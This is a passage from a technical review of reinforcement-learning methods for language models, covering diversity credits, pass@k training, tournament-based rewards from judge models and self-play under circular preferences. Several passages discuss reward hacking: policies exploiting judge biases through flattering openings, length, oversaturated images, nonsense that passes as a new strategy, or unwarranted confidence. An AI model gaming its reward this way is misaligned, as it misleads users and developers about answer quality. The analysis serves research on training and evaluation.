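Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, leave the GRPO advantage as it is and add a diversity credit to it. They represent each answer as a list of numbers and compute m, its average similarity to the other answers in the group. The group's diversity score D is the average of −log(1 + m) over its members. The advantage then becomes

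Aₖ = GRPO advantage + λ × (D of the group − D of the group without sample k).

Suppose three of four answers are identical and the fourth is completely different. The different answer gets a diversity credit of 0.31, and each identical one gets −0.11. Team-GRPO makes the same comparison, apart from a factor of K, so the diversity term follows the true gradient of the diversity score. SetPO adds this term after the group average is subtracted, so the term also keeps its full weight, unlike the pairwise bonuses inside the reward.

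SetPO gives unusual answers diversity credit whether or not they are correct. In a group where every answer is wrong, this credit alone determines which wrong answers become more likely. In groups with both right and wrong answers, correctness usually matters more than diversity if λ is moderate.

With six samples per prompt, adding the credit to GRPO raised average pass@1 across six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 43.4% to 46.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The gains over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with uniform results, were smaller, at about 2 points. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Qwen2.5-3B trained with groups of seven found at least two different correct solutions to 415 problems, up from 351 under GRPO. Pass@k was also higher, and the margin grew with k.

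With Qwen2.5-32B, SetPO beat GRPO by almost 5 points on two competition benchmarks at one attempt per problem, and it stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The lead at one attempt suggests that SetPO made answers more accurate as well as more varied.

*Poly-EPO* multiplies correctness by variety for a whole set at a time. The score of a set of n answers is

(share of correct answers) × (number of distinct strategies)/n.

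A judge model groups the answers by strategy, ignoring whether they are correct. The method forms all 70 sets of 4 from 8 samples. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. The overlapping sets give each answer a different advantage, as in PKPO.

Unlike pass@k, this score can reward failure. Suppose a model always succeeds with algebra and always fails with geometry. Four algebraic answers score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Replacing one with a failed geometric answer raises the score to 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, so training makes such failures more likely. A second replacement would bring the score back to 0.25, and the gain and the loss balance when about 21% of all answers are failed geometric ones. Pass@4 training would push that share towards zero.

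The designers want this effect. They argue that a model should keep refining a promising method even if its first attempts fail, and a correct geometric answer always scores higher than a failed one. But if the model never learns to make the method work, it keeps producing wrong answers because they look different. Nonsense could also satisfy the judge. The model sometimes wrote unintelligible text or guessed an answer without reasoning, so the designers instruct the judge to put such answers in a category that doesn't count as a strategy.

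They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and report gains in pass@k of up to 20% on unseen problems. The gains grew with the number of attempts. In a majority vote over many samples, the model was at least as accurate as those trained with GRPO, although its votes were more divided. On two artificial tasks with endless valid solutions, a smaller model trained the same way found more than five times as many successful strategies as it did under GRPO.

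One comparison method, GRPO with a diversity bonus from the same judge, kept the number of successful strategies roughly constant during training, while *Poly-EPO* increased it. This result may understate what such a bonus can do, because subtracting the group average weakens it.

### Problems the model never solves

A model that fails every time it samples a problem gets no signal from GRPO on that problem. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pass@k training, which gives the most weight to rarely solved problems, helps in this case. The experiment used problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, and applied PKPO's credits with eight samples per problem and several values of k. With larger values of k, the model solved fewer of these problems within eight attempts, and its average accuracy also fell.

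One of their two explanations is that pass@k has nothing to amplify when no answer is correct. The formula gives every answer zero credit in that case, whatever k is. Pass@k training gives a success more weight once it occurs, but it doesn't make the first success more likely.

The other explanation is that credit for wrong answers narrows the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which slows learning when successes are rare. This effect seems to depend on Qu and colleagues' implementation, which may therefore account for some of the decline. They used the raw credits as rewards in GRPO, and by Takashiro and colleagues' formula, subtracting the group average then halves the update at k = 4 and cancels it at k = 8. With MaxPO's baseline, the advantages in a group with a single correct answer are the same for every k, apart from a factor of k/K.

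The ARC-AGI-1 results don't contradict the test, because the models occasionally succeeded there, so pass@k training had successes to give extra weight to. Together, the two experiments suggest that pass@k training helps with problems a model seldom solves but does little for those it never solves.

Qu and colleagues' own method, also called POPE, makes the first success easier to reach. For each hard problem, it adds a second version of the prompt that contains the opening of a human-written solution. The model trains on both versions. On the hard problems without hints, the results were:

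| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary, hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE, hard problems with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

These are training problems, but pass@16 also rose on the 2025 HMMT competition. It was 53.0% before training, 63.8% after ordinary training on the hard problems, and 67.5% with POPE. Imitating the full human solutions lowered pass@16 to 48.1%.

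### Wider ability or slower narrowing

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems or only makes it find known solutions more reliably, and *Poly-EPO* cites work on both sides. A fair test gives the trained and untrained models many attempts each. In *Poly-EPO*'s experiments, the untrained model overtook the models trained with GRPO, with or without the diversity bonus, at 32 attempts and stayed ahead with more, so those methods had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

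Much of the gain from pass@k training and its relatives could come from avoiding this loss. A method can have a higher pass@k than GRPO without improving on the starting model, because GRPO may have fallen below that model. The rising number of successful strategies under *Poly-EPO* is somewhat better evidence of widening. But the number counts strategies only among correct answers during training, so it can also rise because more answers are correct. The judge that counts the strategies was also used to compute the training reward.

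POPE gives the clearest evidence that training can make a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Ordinary training achieved much of this when the hard problems weren't mixed with easy ones, and most of the further improvement came from hints that led to a first success. For problems a model can barely solve, the choice of training problems and starting points may matter more than how training divides credit for the best answer in a group.

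## Case: tournaments among a model's own answers

Training for the best answer in a group works only if someone can check the answers. A travel plan or a research report has no answer key, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, score each answer. Several recent methods instead hold a tournament in which the judge compares the answers to a prompt with each other, and each answer's rank becomes its reward.

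The ranks in a group always add up to the same total, so subtracting the group average changes only the size of the training step. This avoids one problem from the earlier cases. It is less clear whether ranks are more reliable than scores, and ranks leave out some of the information in the scores.

### Why scores stop being useful

As a policy improves, its answers become more alike and the judge's scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*ArenaRL*, 2026) had a judge score the same answers several times. The judge's scores for a single answer varied about as much as its scores for different answers.

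GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the judge's errors when the scores are close together. Suppose four answers score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 early in training, and four later answers score 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87. Both groups get the same advantages: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the judge overrates the worst answer in each group by 0.04, the early one still ranks last, but the later one ranks first.

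Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe the same problem in image generation. With one scoring model, training led to oversaturated images, and with another, to unnaturally dark ones, while the scores kept rising. Their method generates eight images per prompt, has a judge compare every pair, and rewards each image with its win rate:

wₖ = (number of siblings that image k beats) / (K − 1).

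Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so dividing by their standard deviation no longer magnifies tiny differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the later group above, a correct ranking gives rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO turns into exactly the same advantages as the bunched scores. Ranking can help only if the judge orders similar answers more accurately when given them together, or if the sizes of the gaps between scores are misleading.

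In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ignoring the gaps between an ordinary reward model's scores and using only their order. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others get evenly spaced values in between. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, and GPT-5 compared the results with GRPO's after the same number of training steps. GOPO won 46% to 62% of these comparisons, usually a little over half.

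GOPO also reached GRPO's final validation score in about half the steps. Some of this speed may come from larger updates. In groups of eight, GOPO's advantages are typically 31% larger than GRPO's, and Choi and colleagues confirm that its policy moves away from the original model faster.

In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) tried both changes on writing tasks. GRPO reached 72.9 and 73.1 on WritingBench, a test of writing in many fields, when it used the scores of two existing reward models. Converting those scores to ranks raised the results to 73.6 and 74.7. With a new reward model that reads several answers together and ranks them, the result was 81.3. Comparing answers side by side therefore seems to matter more than ignoring the gaps between scores, although the new reward model also had different training data.

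### How ArenaRL runs a tournament

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba developed ArenaRL to train agents, language models that work in several steps and call tools such as web search or a route planner. For each request, the current policy writes one answer greedily, always choosing the most probable next word, and samples the others at random.

The judge reads a list of criteria and two answers at a time, each with its reasoning and tool calls. It scores each answer, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. The answer with the higher total wins.

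Comparing every pair, known as a round-robin, would take 28 comparisons for eight answers and 120 for sixteen. ArenaRL needs only 14 and 30. For a group of eight, it works as follows:

1. The judge compares the greedy answer with each of the other seven, and the scores give a provisional ranking, or seeding.
2. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on. Losers drop out until one answer is left, which takes seven more comparisons.
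3. Answers rank by how far they got. Those that dropped out in the same round rank by their average scores.
4. The winner gets a reward of 1, the runner-up 6/7, the next answer 5/7, and so on down to 0. GRPO then normalises these rewards, which gives the winner an advantage of 1.53 and the last answer −1.53.

Seeding keeps the best answers from meeting in the first round, where one of them would drop out and get a low rank. The greedy answer also takes a place in the ranking, but Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the policy draws every answer at random, so the theorem applies only approximately here.

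Zhang and colleagues compared several tournament formats on travel planning, using groups of eight answers. They measured how often judges preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer from a strong commercial model, excluding ties. After learning from example solutions but before tournament training, the model won 16.4% of the time.

| Format | Comparisons for eight answers | Win rate after training |
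|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer against each of the others | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (answers with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Full round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination did almost as well as the full round-robin with half the computation. The test had only 250 requests, so gaps of two or three points between formats could be due to chance. Every format clearly improved on the starting model.

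### How much of ArenaRL's lead comes from ranking

The main experiments used groups of 16 for travel planning and writing, and groups of 8 for research tasks. All started from Qwen3-8B-Base fine-tuned on example solutions.

| Measure | Examples only | GRPO with scores | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research tasks, win rate among valid outputs | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
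| Research tasks, valid outputs | 32% | 17% | 99% |
| Writing, average score on three benchmarks | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

The GRPO runs gave the judge only the final answer, whereas ArenaRL also gave its judge the reasoning and tool calls. The evaluation covered both, with two of the seven criteria for research tasks concerning the research plan and the use of tools, so ArenaRL's training reward was closer to the test. This can't explain the whole difference, because ArenaRL also led by a wide margin on criteria such as clarity (61.6% against 11.8%). But the experiment can't separate the benefit of ranking from the benefit of giving the judge more information.

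The win rates on research tasks are hard to compare because they count only valid outputs. GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 of the 100 test requests, and ArenaRL's 64.3% is based on 99. If invalid outputs counted as losses, GRPO's win rate would fall to about 4%, while ArenaRL's would stay at about 64%.

However, much of that larger gap reflects whether the model finished at all. Zhang and colleagues attribute most failures to models hitting the length limit before they reached an answer. A penalty for unfinished responses might have fixed much of this without a tournament.

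These problems affect the writing results less, because the tasks need no tools and most of the answers are complete. ArenaRL beat GRPO by 6.7 points on writing, which is better evidence for ranking than the larger differences on agent tasks.

ArenaRL's win rate on travel planning also rose with group size, from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with groups of eight and 41.8% with groups of sixteen. Vojnovic and Yun showed that in groups of two, GRPO's normalisation already reduces scores to a win and a loss. A tournament of two can therefore improve on scoring only by picking the better answer more reliably.

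### Repeating the tournament

The result of a single knockout tournament depends heavily on the draw, so *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) holds several tournaments among the same answers, with a new random draw each time. The judge splits eight answers into pairs or groups of four, half of each group advances, and every answer that advances gets a point. After the last tournament, the method rescales the total points so that the highest total becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0.

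Repeated elimination isn't just a cheaper way to approximate a round-robin, because it rewards the top place much more. If a perfectly consistent judge ran many tournaments in pairs among eight answers, the average rewards would be:

| Format | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full round-robin | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Repeated elimination | 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0 |

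In an elimination tournament, the second-best answer never wins and sometimes meets the best one in the first round. Elimination therefore favours risk, as does training for the best answer in a group. An approach that comes first half the time and last otherwise averages 0.5 in both a round-robin and repeated elimination tournaments. An approach that reliably comes second earns more than that in a round-robin but slightly less under repeated elimination. ArenaRL avoids this effect by spacing its rewards evenly.

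Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search and tested it on Deep Research Bench. After two passes through the training data, their best setting scored 55.09, compared with 50.57 for a full round-robin and 50.71 for GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises the score for each criterion separately. The abstract reports a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, but that is the lead over the round-robin. GDPO scored slightly higher, which reduces the lead to 4.38 points.

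Even 4.38 probably overstates the advantage, because it compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single run of each baseline. Scores varied widely with the number of tournaments per group:

| Tournaments per group | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Groups of four, first pass | Groups of four, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
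| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The setting with the best final score had the lowest of the ten scores after the first pass. Yang and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different stages of training. Chance seems likelier to explain much of the variation, since each number comes from one training run and more repeats should only make the ranking more accurate. The ten final scores average 51.8, about one point above GDPO.

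Scores from a second judge, which was not used in training, are better evidence for the tournaments. Among models from the first pass, the four tournament models scored between 38.6 and 43.1, the round-robin model 35.5 and the GDPO model 33.5. The differences were small on HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, where the best tournament setting scored 52.5, the round-robin 51.7 and the best method without comparisons 50.6.

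Comparisons also slow training, which took 11.5 hours on average with separate scores, 60 to 73 hours with one to four tournaments per group, and 89 hours with a full round-robin.

### Models that rank their own answers

The judge can also be the model in training. Moonshot AI used this approach for Kimi K2, released in 2025. On tasks without an answer key, the model writes several answers, then ranks them by comparing pairs on written criteria such as clarity and relevance.

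Moonshot AI first used examples of preferred answers to train Kimi K2 as a judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept training the judge on the current policy's answers to tasks with checkable results. Moonshot intended this to keep the judge's standards tied to objective results and to improve its judgement on other tasks. Kimi K2's benchmark scores can't be used to tell how well this works, because they reflect the whole training process.

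*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B without any outside check. The model writes four answers and judges each pair four times, with the answers in reversed order half the time. An answer's reward is based on its win rate. Each judgement also earns a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

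The reward for judging makes the model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If most judgements favour the longer answer, the judge earns its reward by favouring it too.

### What a rank leaves out

The best answer in a group gets the same reward however good it is. If all eight travel plans exceed the user's budget, the least bad one still gets 1. This can help early in training, when every answer is poor and a right-or-wrong reward would provide no signal. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one travel task without example solutions, and its win rate rose from 0 to 71% in 160 steps. But a model can also learn to prefer one unacceptable answer to another.

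Ranks also leave out the size of a lead. Scores of 9, 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranks as scores of 9, 8.9, 2 and 1. This is useful when the gaps are mostly noise, but it loses important information when one plan works and the others rely on flights that don't exist. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the ranking can depend on which answers are paired against each other.

The standard also rises as the policy improves. A plan that beats 90% of its siblings early in training earns 0.9 on average, but the same plan earns 0.5 once the policy has improved enough that it beats only half of them. With win rates or ArenaRL's evenly spaced rewards, the average reward of every group is exactly ½, so a plot of it stays flat whether the model is getting better or worse.

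Yang and colleagues therefore measure progress on separate tests and use the reward curve only to check that the calculation is working. Choi and colleagues train on ranks but plot the average of the original reward-model scores. These scores show whether the reward model rates the new answers higher, but not whether people would prefer them.

Another solution is to compare answers with a reference answer that stays fixed throughout training. ArenaRL's greedy answer isn't fixed, because it comes from the current policy and improves along with it. ArenaRL's test does use fixed reference answers, so the win rate there could rise from 16.4% to 41.8% while the average training reward stayed at ½.

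The training reward could also come from comparisons with a fixed anchor. The reward would then rise as the model improved, but it would stop distinguishing between answers once nearly all of them beat the anchor. A single reference also gives a coarser ranking, which may be why comparing answers only with the greedy one did worse than the full tournament.

Designers can also add an absolute reward to the relative one. Yang and colleagues give one point for following the required format, which sets a minimum standard for format but not for content. If only the lowest-ranked answer in a group has the right format, the highest-ranked answer earns no more than the lowest-ranked one.

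For mathematics, Niu and colleagues give a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, then add a bonus of at most 0.1 based on the answer's rank. Correct answers rank above wrong ones, and much shorter correct answers rank above longer ones. A wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one, and groups in which all answers are correct still provide a training signal.

When all eight answers are correct, the one ranked last gets no bonus. Its advantage is then −0.06, or −1.58 after division by the standard deviation, so training would make a correct answer less likely. Niu and colleagues therefore don't let the advantage of a correct answer fall below −0.001 or that of a wrong answer rise above 0.001.

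With this mixed reward, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 65.9% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for GRPO, and its answers were 23% shorter. In a test with a smaller model, average accuracy fell from 47.1% to 45.7% when the ranking ignored correctness.

### Does ranking stop a model from exploiting its judge?

Ranking limits how much a model can gain from a flaw in the judge. An image that gets an absurdly high score for dark colours can only come first, and its reward is 1 however large its lead. But the model still gains from a flaw that changes the order of answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one opens by complimenting the user and the judge prefers it 60% of the time. The compliment raises that answer's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6, so training makes compliments more common. As the answers become more similar in quality, such preferences decide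 more of the comparisons.

Wang and colleagues report that images from Pref-GRPO were neither oversaturated nor unnaturally dark. The model also scored 69.5 on their test of how well images match prompts, compared with 63.6 after training on scores given to each image separately. However, the comparisons came from a different judge than the scores, and that judge was better, which may explain part of the improvement.

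The paper's quality measures can't settle the question either. Pref-GRPO did best on all three measures not used in training, but the model that produced oversaturated images also beat the untrained model on all three, so these measures evidently don't detect the problem.

Yang and colleagues' results with a second judge provide some evidence that ranking reduces exploitation. Among six baselines, GRPO with a separate score for each criterion came second according to the training judge but last according to the new one. The round-robin came first with both. This suggests that the scored model had learned to produce answers that its training judge in particular favored, although the evidence comes from only one training run. The two judges also belong to the same model family and may share preferences.

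One of the two judges used to evaluate ArenaRL was the model that had ranked the answers in training. Human evaluators agreed with the automatic verdicts 73.9% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the trained model didn't merely learn the judge's preferences. That figure suggests the judges are reasonably good, but showing whether the trained model had learned to exploit them would require comparing agreement before and after training.

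The safeguards that designers add show that comparisons still have biases. Ou and colleagues count a win only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and they give shorter winners more credit. The length limit creates a new incentive to match the length of the other answers. By their formula, an answer much longer or shorter than all the others can't win any comparison and gets no reward, however good it is.

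Kimi K2's criteria forbid opening compliments and sentences that explain why the answer is good, since both could help an answer win comparisons without making it more useful. The criteria also discourage disclaimers and favour a single, clear answer, so the model may learn to sound confident when the evidence is uncertain.

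## Case: self-play when preferences run in a circle

A tournament compares an answer with the policy's other current answers, so the reward for a fixed answer changes during training. If the judge ranks answers in one consistent order of quality, the competing answers only get better, but if its preferences run in a circle, an answer can start losing because training has made it common, and the policy may never converge.

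### A reward that moves with the policy

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), the authors introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. It uses no reward model. The policy produces several samples, a judge compares them, and each sample's reward is its win rate against the others. Let P(y, y′) be +1 if the judge always prefers y to y′, −1 if it always prefers y′, and 0 if it is indifferent. The expected reward of an answer y at step t is then

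rₜ(y) = E[ P(y, y′) ], with y′ drawn from the current policy πₜ.

Suppose the judge always prefers a to c, c to d, and d to a. No fixed scores could produce these preferences, because a would have to score higher than c, c higher than d, and d higher than a. If the policy gives a 50% of the time, c 30% and d 20%, the expected rewards are:

- a: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1
- c: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3
- d: 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

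Answer a is the most common, but d grows fastest because it beats a. Once d is common, c does well against it, and once c is common, a does well again.

With very small steps, SPO's update follows the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, in which each answer's share grows at a rate equal to its score minus the policy's average score. Here the average score and the sum of the three scores are always zero, so the three growth rates sum to zero and the product of the shares stays constant. The product starts at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, but an equal mixture would give 0.037, so the policy circles the equal mixture without reaching it, and each share swings between about 18% and 52%. Larger steps shrink the product, so the policy spirals outwards.

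GRPO's baseline changes only the length of these steps, so it can't stop what Gao and colleagues describe as a rotation.

### The minimax winner

Swamy and colleagues aim for the minimax winner, the policy whose worst result against any rival policy is as good as possible:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π, π′),

where P(π, π′) is the average preference between an answer from π and one from π′. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred answer. In the circle it is the equal mixture, against which every answer scores zero. Every other mixture has a weakness. The policy with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, loses 60% of its comparisons with a policy that always gives d.

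A standard way to find an equilibrium is to train two policies against each other with a no-regret rule. Under such a rule, the gap between a policy's average score and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks towards zero. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. Preferences are antisymmetric (P(y, y′) = −P(y′, y)), so an answer earns the same score whichever player gives it. If both players start with the same policy and use the same rule, they make the same updates and their policies stay identical. Dropping the second player saves memory and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

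The guarantee covers the average of all the policies that training passes through. A policy always scores zero against itself, so under a no-regret rule no fixed rival can average much more than zero against the successive policies. This average equals the rival's score against the average policy, so no rival can beat the average policy by much. The argument doesn't limit how badly any single policy, including the last one, can lose.

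In the circle, the average over one lap is exactly the minimax winner. The share of a returns to its starting value, so its score averages zero over the lap. That score is the share of c minus the share of d, so c and d are equally common on average. The same reasoning applied to c shows that a and d are also equally common on average.

To use the average policy, a developer would have to store many versions of the model and pick one at random for each answer. The practical version of SPO instead returns the single policy that does best on validation data.

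This trouble does not arise with a single quality scale. If the judge preferred a to d as well as to c, the scores at the same shares would be 0.5 for a, −0.3 for c and −0.8 for d. As a takes over, its score falls to zero because it is mostly compared with copies of itself, but it stays ahead of the others, and self-play converges to it. Swamy and colleagues prove that when one answer beats all others by a clear margin, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T in general.

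Most reward models assume such a scale by using the Bradley–Terry model, where the log odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their scores. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that under this assumption the same policy maximises the win rate against every possible opponent, so it doesn't matter that the opponent changes during training.

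### What the control experiments found

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on a small choice problem and on simulated robots, not on language models. Their baseline was a reward model that they kept updating on new comparisons, so outdated data can't explain the differences.

In the choice problem, three groups of raters each had consistent preferences over three options, but their combined preferences ran in a circle, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox. If one third of raters rank the options a, c, d, another third c, d, a, and the rest d, a, c, then two thirds prefer a to c, two thirds prefer c to d, and two thirds prefer d to a. For various group sizes, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training with the reward model typically ended on a single option.

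A second experiment with circular preferences used a four-legged robot on a plane divided into 45-degree slices. A run that ended in one slice lost to a run that ended in the next, and within a slice, the run that ended farther from the centre won. During training, the robot's final position moved around the plane in full circles. Averaged over training, its final positions were spread around the circle, as the minimax winner's should be. But at any one time the robot went to one place, and a rival could beat it by stopping one slice ahead.

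The other experiments had no circles:

- When the preferred run was simply the one with the higher true reward, SPO learned as fast as the reward model or faster.
- When some preferences were flipped at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because it has no model to average out the noise.
- When the robot had to earn as much as possible but stay below a limit in the last quarter of the run, SPO learned to earn most of its reward early. The reward model, which scores each moment separately, often failed to teach this.

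### Getting the last policy to settle

Other methods aim to make the final policy converge, so that nobody has to store the earlier ones. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise each player for drifting from a reference policy μ. The first player's payoff becomes

Pr(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another and τ is the weight of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, also replaces the opponent with a blend of the current policy and the reference. They prove that after T steps the last policy's distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The pull towards the reference turns the endless loop into an inward spiral.

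The penalty also moves the equilibrium. In the circle, with a reference of 50% a, 30% c and 20% d and τ = 0.05, the policy settles at about 35% a, 30% c and 35% d. A policy that always gives d would beat it 52.4% of the time. A larger τ speeds up convergence but increases this shift in the equilibrium.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, remove the error by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. In the example, a second round that uses the first round's result as its reference settles at 33.0%, 33.2% and 33.8%, and further rounds come closer to the equal mixture. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that the results of successive rounds converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

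Another approach is to anticipate how the scores will change. Zhang, Fazel and Du (2025) study an update that counts the latest scores twice and subtracts the previous ones. Without any penalty, the last policy converges exponentially fast, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The circle meets this condition, but for a language model, such an equilibrium would have to give even nonsensical texts a positive probability. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, then updates the old policy using the scores found there.

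These proofs mostly assume that a policy can set each answer's probability freely. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead analyses policies defined by parameters, such as neural networks. It proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability, but also finds that the method may be unstable. To address this, it embeds self-play in a series of steps that each stay close to the previous policy.

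### Results with language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. Their blended opponent gives the original model a weight β, so β = 0 is pure self-play and β = 1 uses only the original model as the opponent. The model trained with β = 0.125 beat the pure self-play model in 59% of comparisons and the β = 1 model in 84%. It also won 55% to 73% of comparisons against models trained against a running average of their past parameters. The researchers did not tune each method separately, so they present these results as an illustration rather than a ranking.

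Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be safer in three rounds of self-play. As judged by GPT-4o, its win rate against the original model was 52% after the first round, 70% after the second and 80% after the third. With the same prompts but no self-play, it won only 30% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. Four rounds of self-play raised Llama-3-8B's average score on benchmarks of broader abilities only from 33.2 to 34.0.

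These gains show that continually updating the opponent helps, but not that handling circular preferences does. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, where we would expect few circular preferences.

Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method, raises a similar question. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues re-implemented its practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). In each of three rounds, the model writes answers to new prompts, GPT-4o rates them alongside its own answer, and the model trains on pairs whose ratings differ widely, plus some pairs from earlier rounds. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

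Removing GPT-4o's answers or the pairs from earlier rounds lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, so the gains depend partly on a stronger teacher and on reusing earlier pairs. GPT-4o was also the judge in the evaluation, and each result comes from a single run.

The method's convergence guarantee applies only to a mixture of the policies from all rounds, but the practical version keeps just one policy. The practical version also can't respond to circular preferences, because GPT-4o gives each answer a numerical score, and such scores always rank the answers to a prompt in a single order.

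Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, do model circles explicitly. Their preference model adds two parts:

score(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′).

The first part is an ordinary difference in quality. In the second, v(y) is a list of numbers describing the answer, and W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the answers flips the sign, which allows preferences to run in a circle. Self-play begins mainly with the quality part and gradually adds the circular part. With Gemma-2B-it, the new preference model improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 1.23%. The best policy trained this way reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 44.75%, higher than that of self-play with a Bradley–Terry model. The training schedule also changed, so the circular part may not explain all of the improvement.

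Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly optimise win rates do worse in practice than their theory suggests, because their objectives are hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. For current language models, stable training may therefore matter more than the choice of equilibrium.

### How common are circular preferences?

The case for using these methods on language models depends partly on whether real preferences run in circles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under two models of how preferences vary, the probability of a circle in the majority preferences of three or more raters approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. For three raters who rank three answers at random, the probability is 1/18, or about 6%. But eight answers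 contain 56 sets of three, so a circle somewhere among them is much more likely.

The circle in the theorem may not include the best answers. If one answer beats every other, self-play converges to it, however many circles there are among the rest. Real raters also agree with each other far more than random rankings do, at least about clearly bad answers.

Several studies have measured how often language models judge in circles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot answers from sets of three models. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models judge the coherence of summaries. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined long answers to questions. If a coin flip decided each pairwise comparison among three answers, the preferences would form a circle 25% of the time.

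| Judge | Study | Sets of three judged inconsistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| Four models, including GPT-4o mini | Gupta and Kumar | 0.8–4.1% |
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% |

Much of this circularity looks like judge error. GPT-3.5-Turbo was nearly as inconsistent as coin flips, and Xu and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to judges favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no circles among 20 models. Gupta and Kumar found at least one circle in 33% to 67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. But they also found that rankings corrected for circles agreed no better with human ratings, and they conclude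 that the circles are sparse noise.

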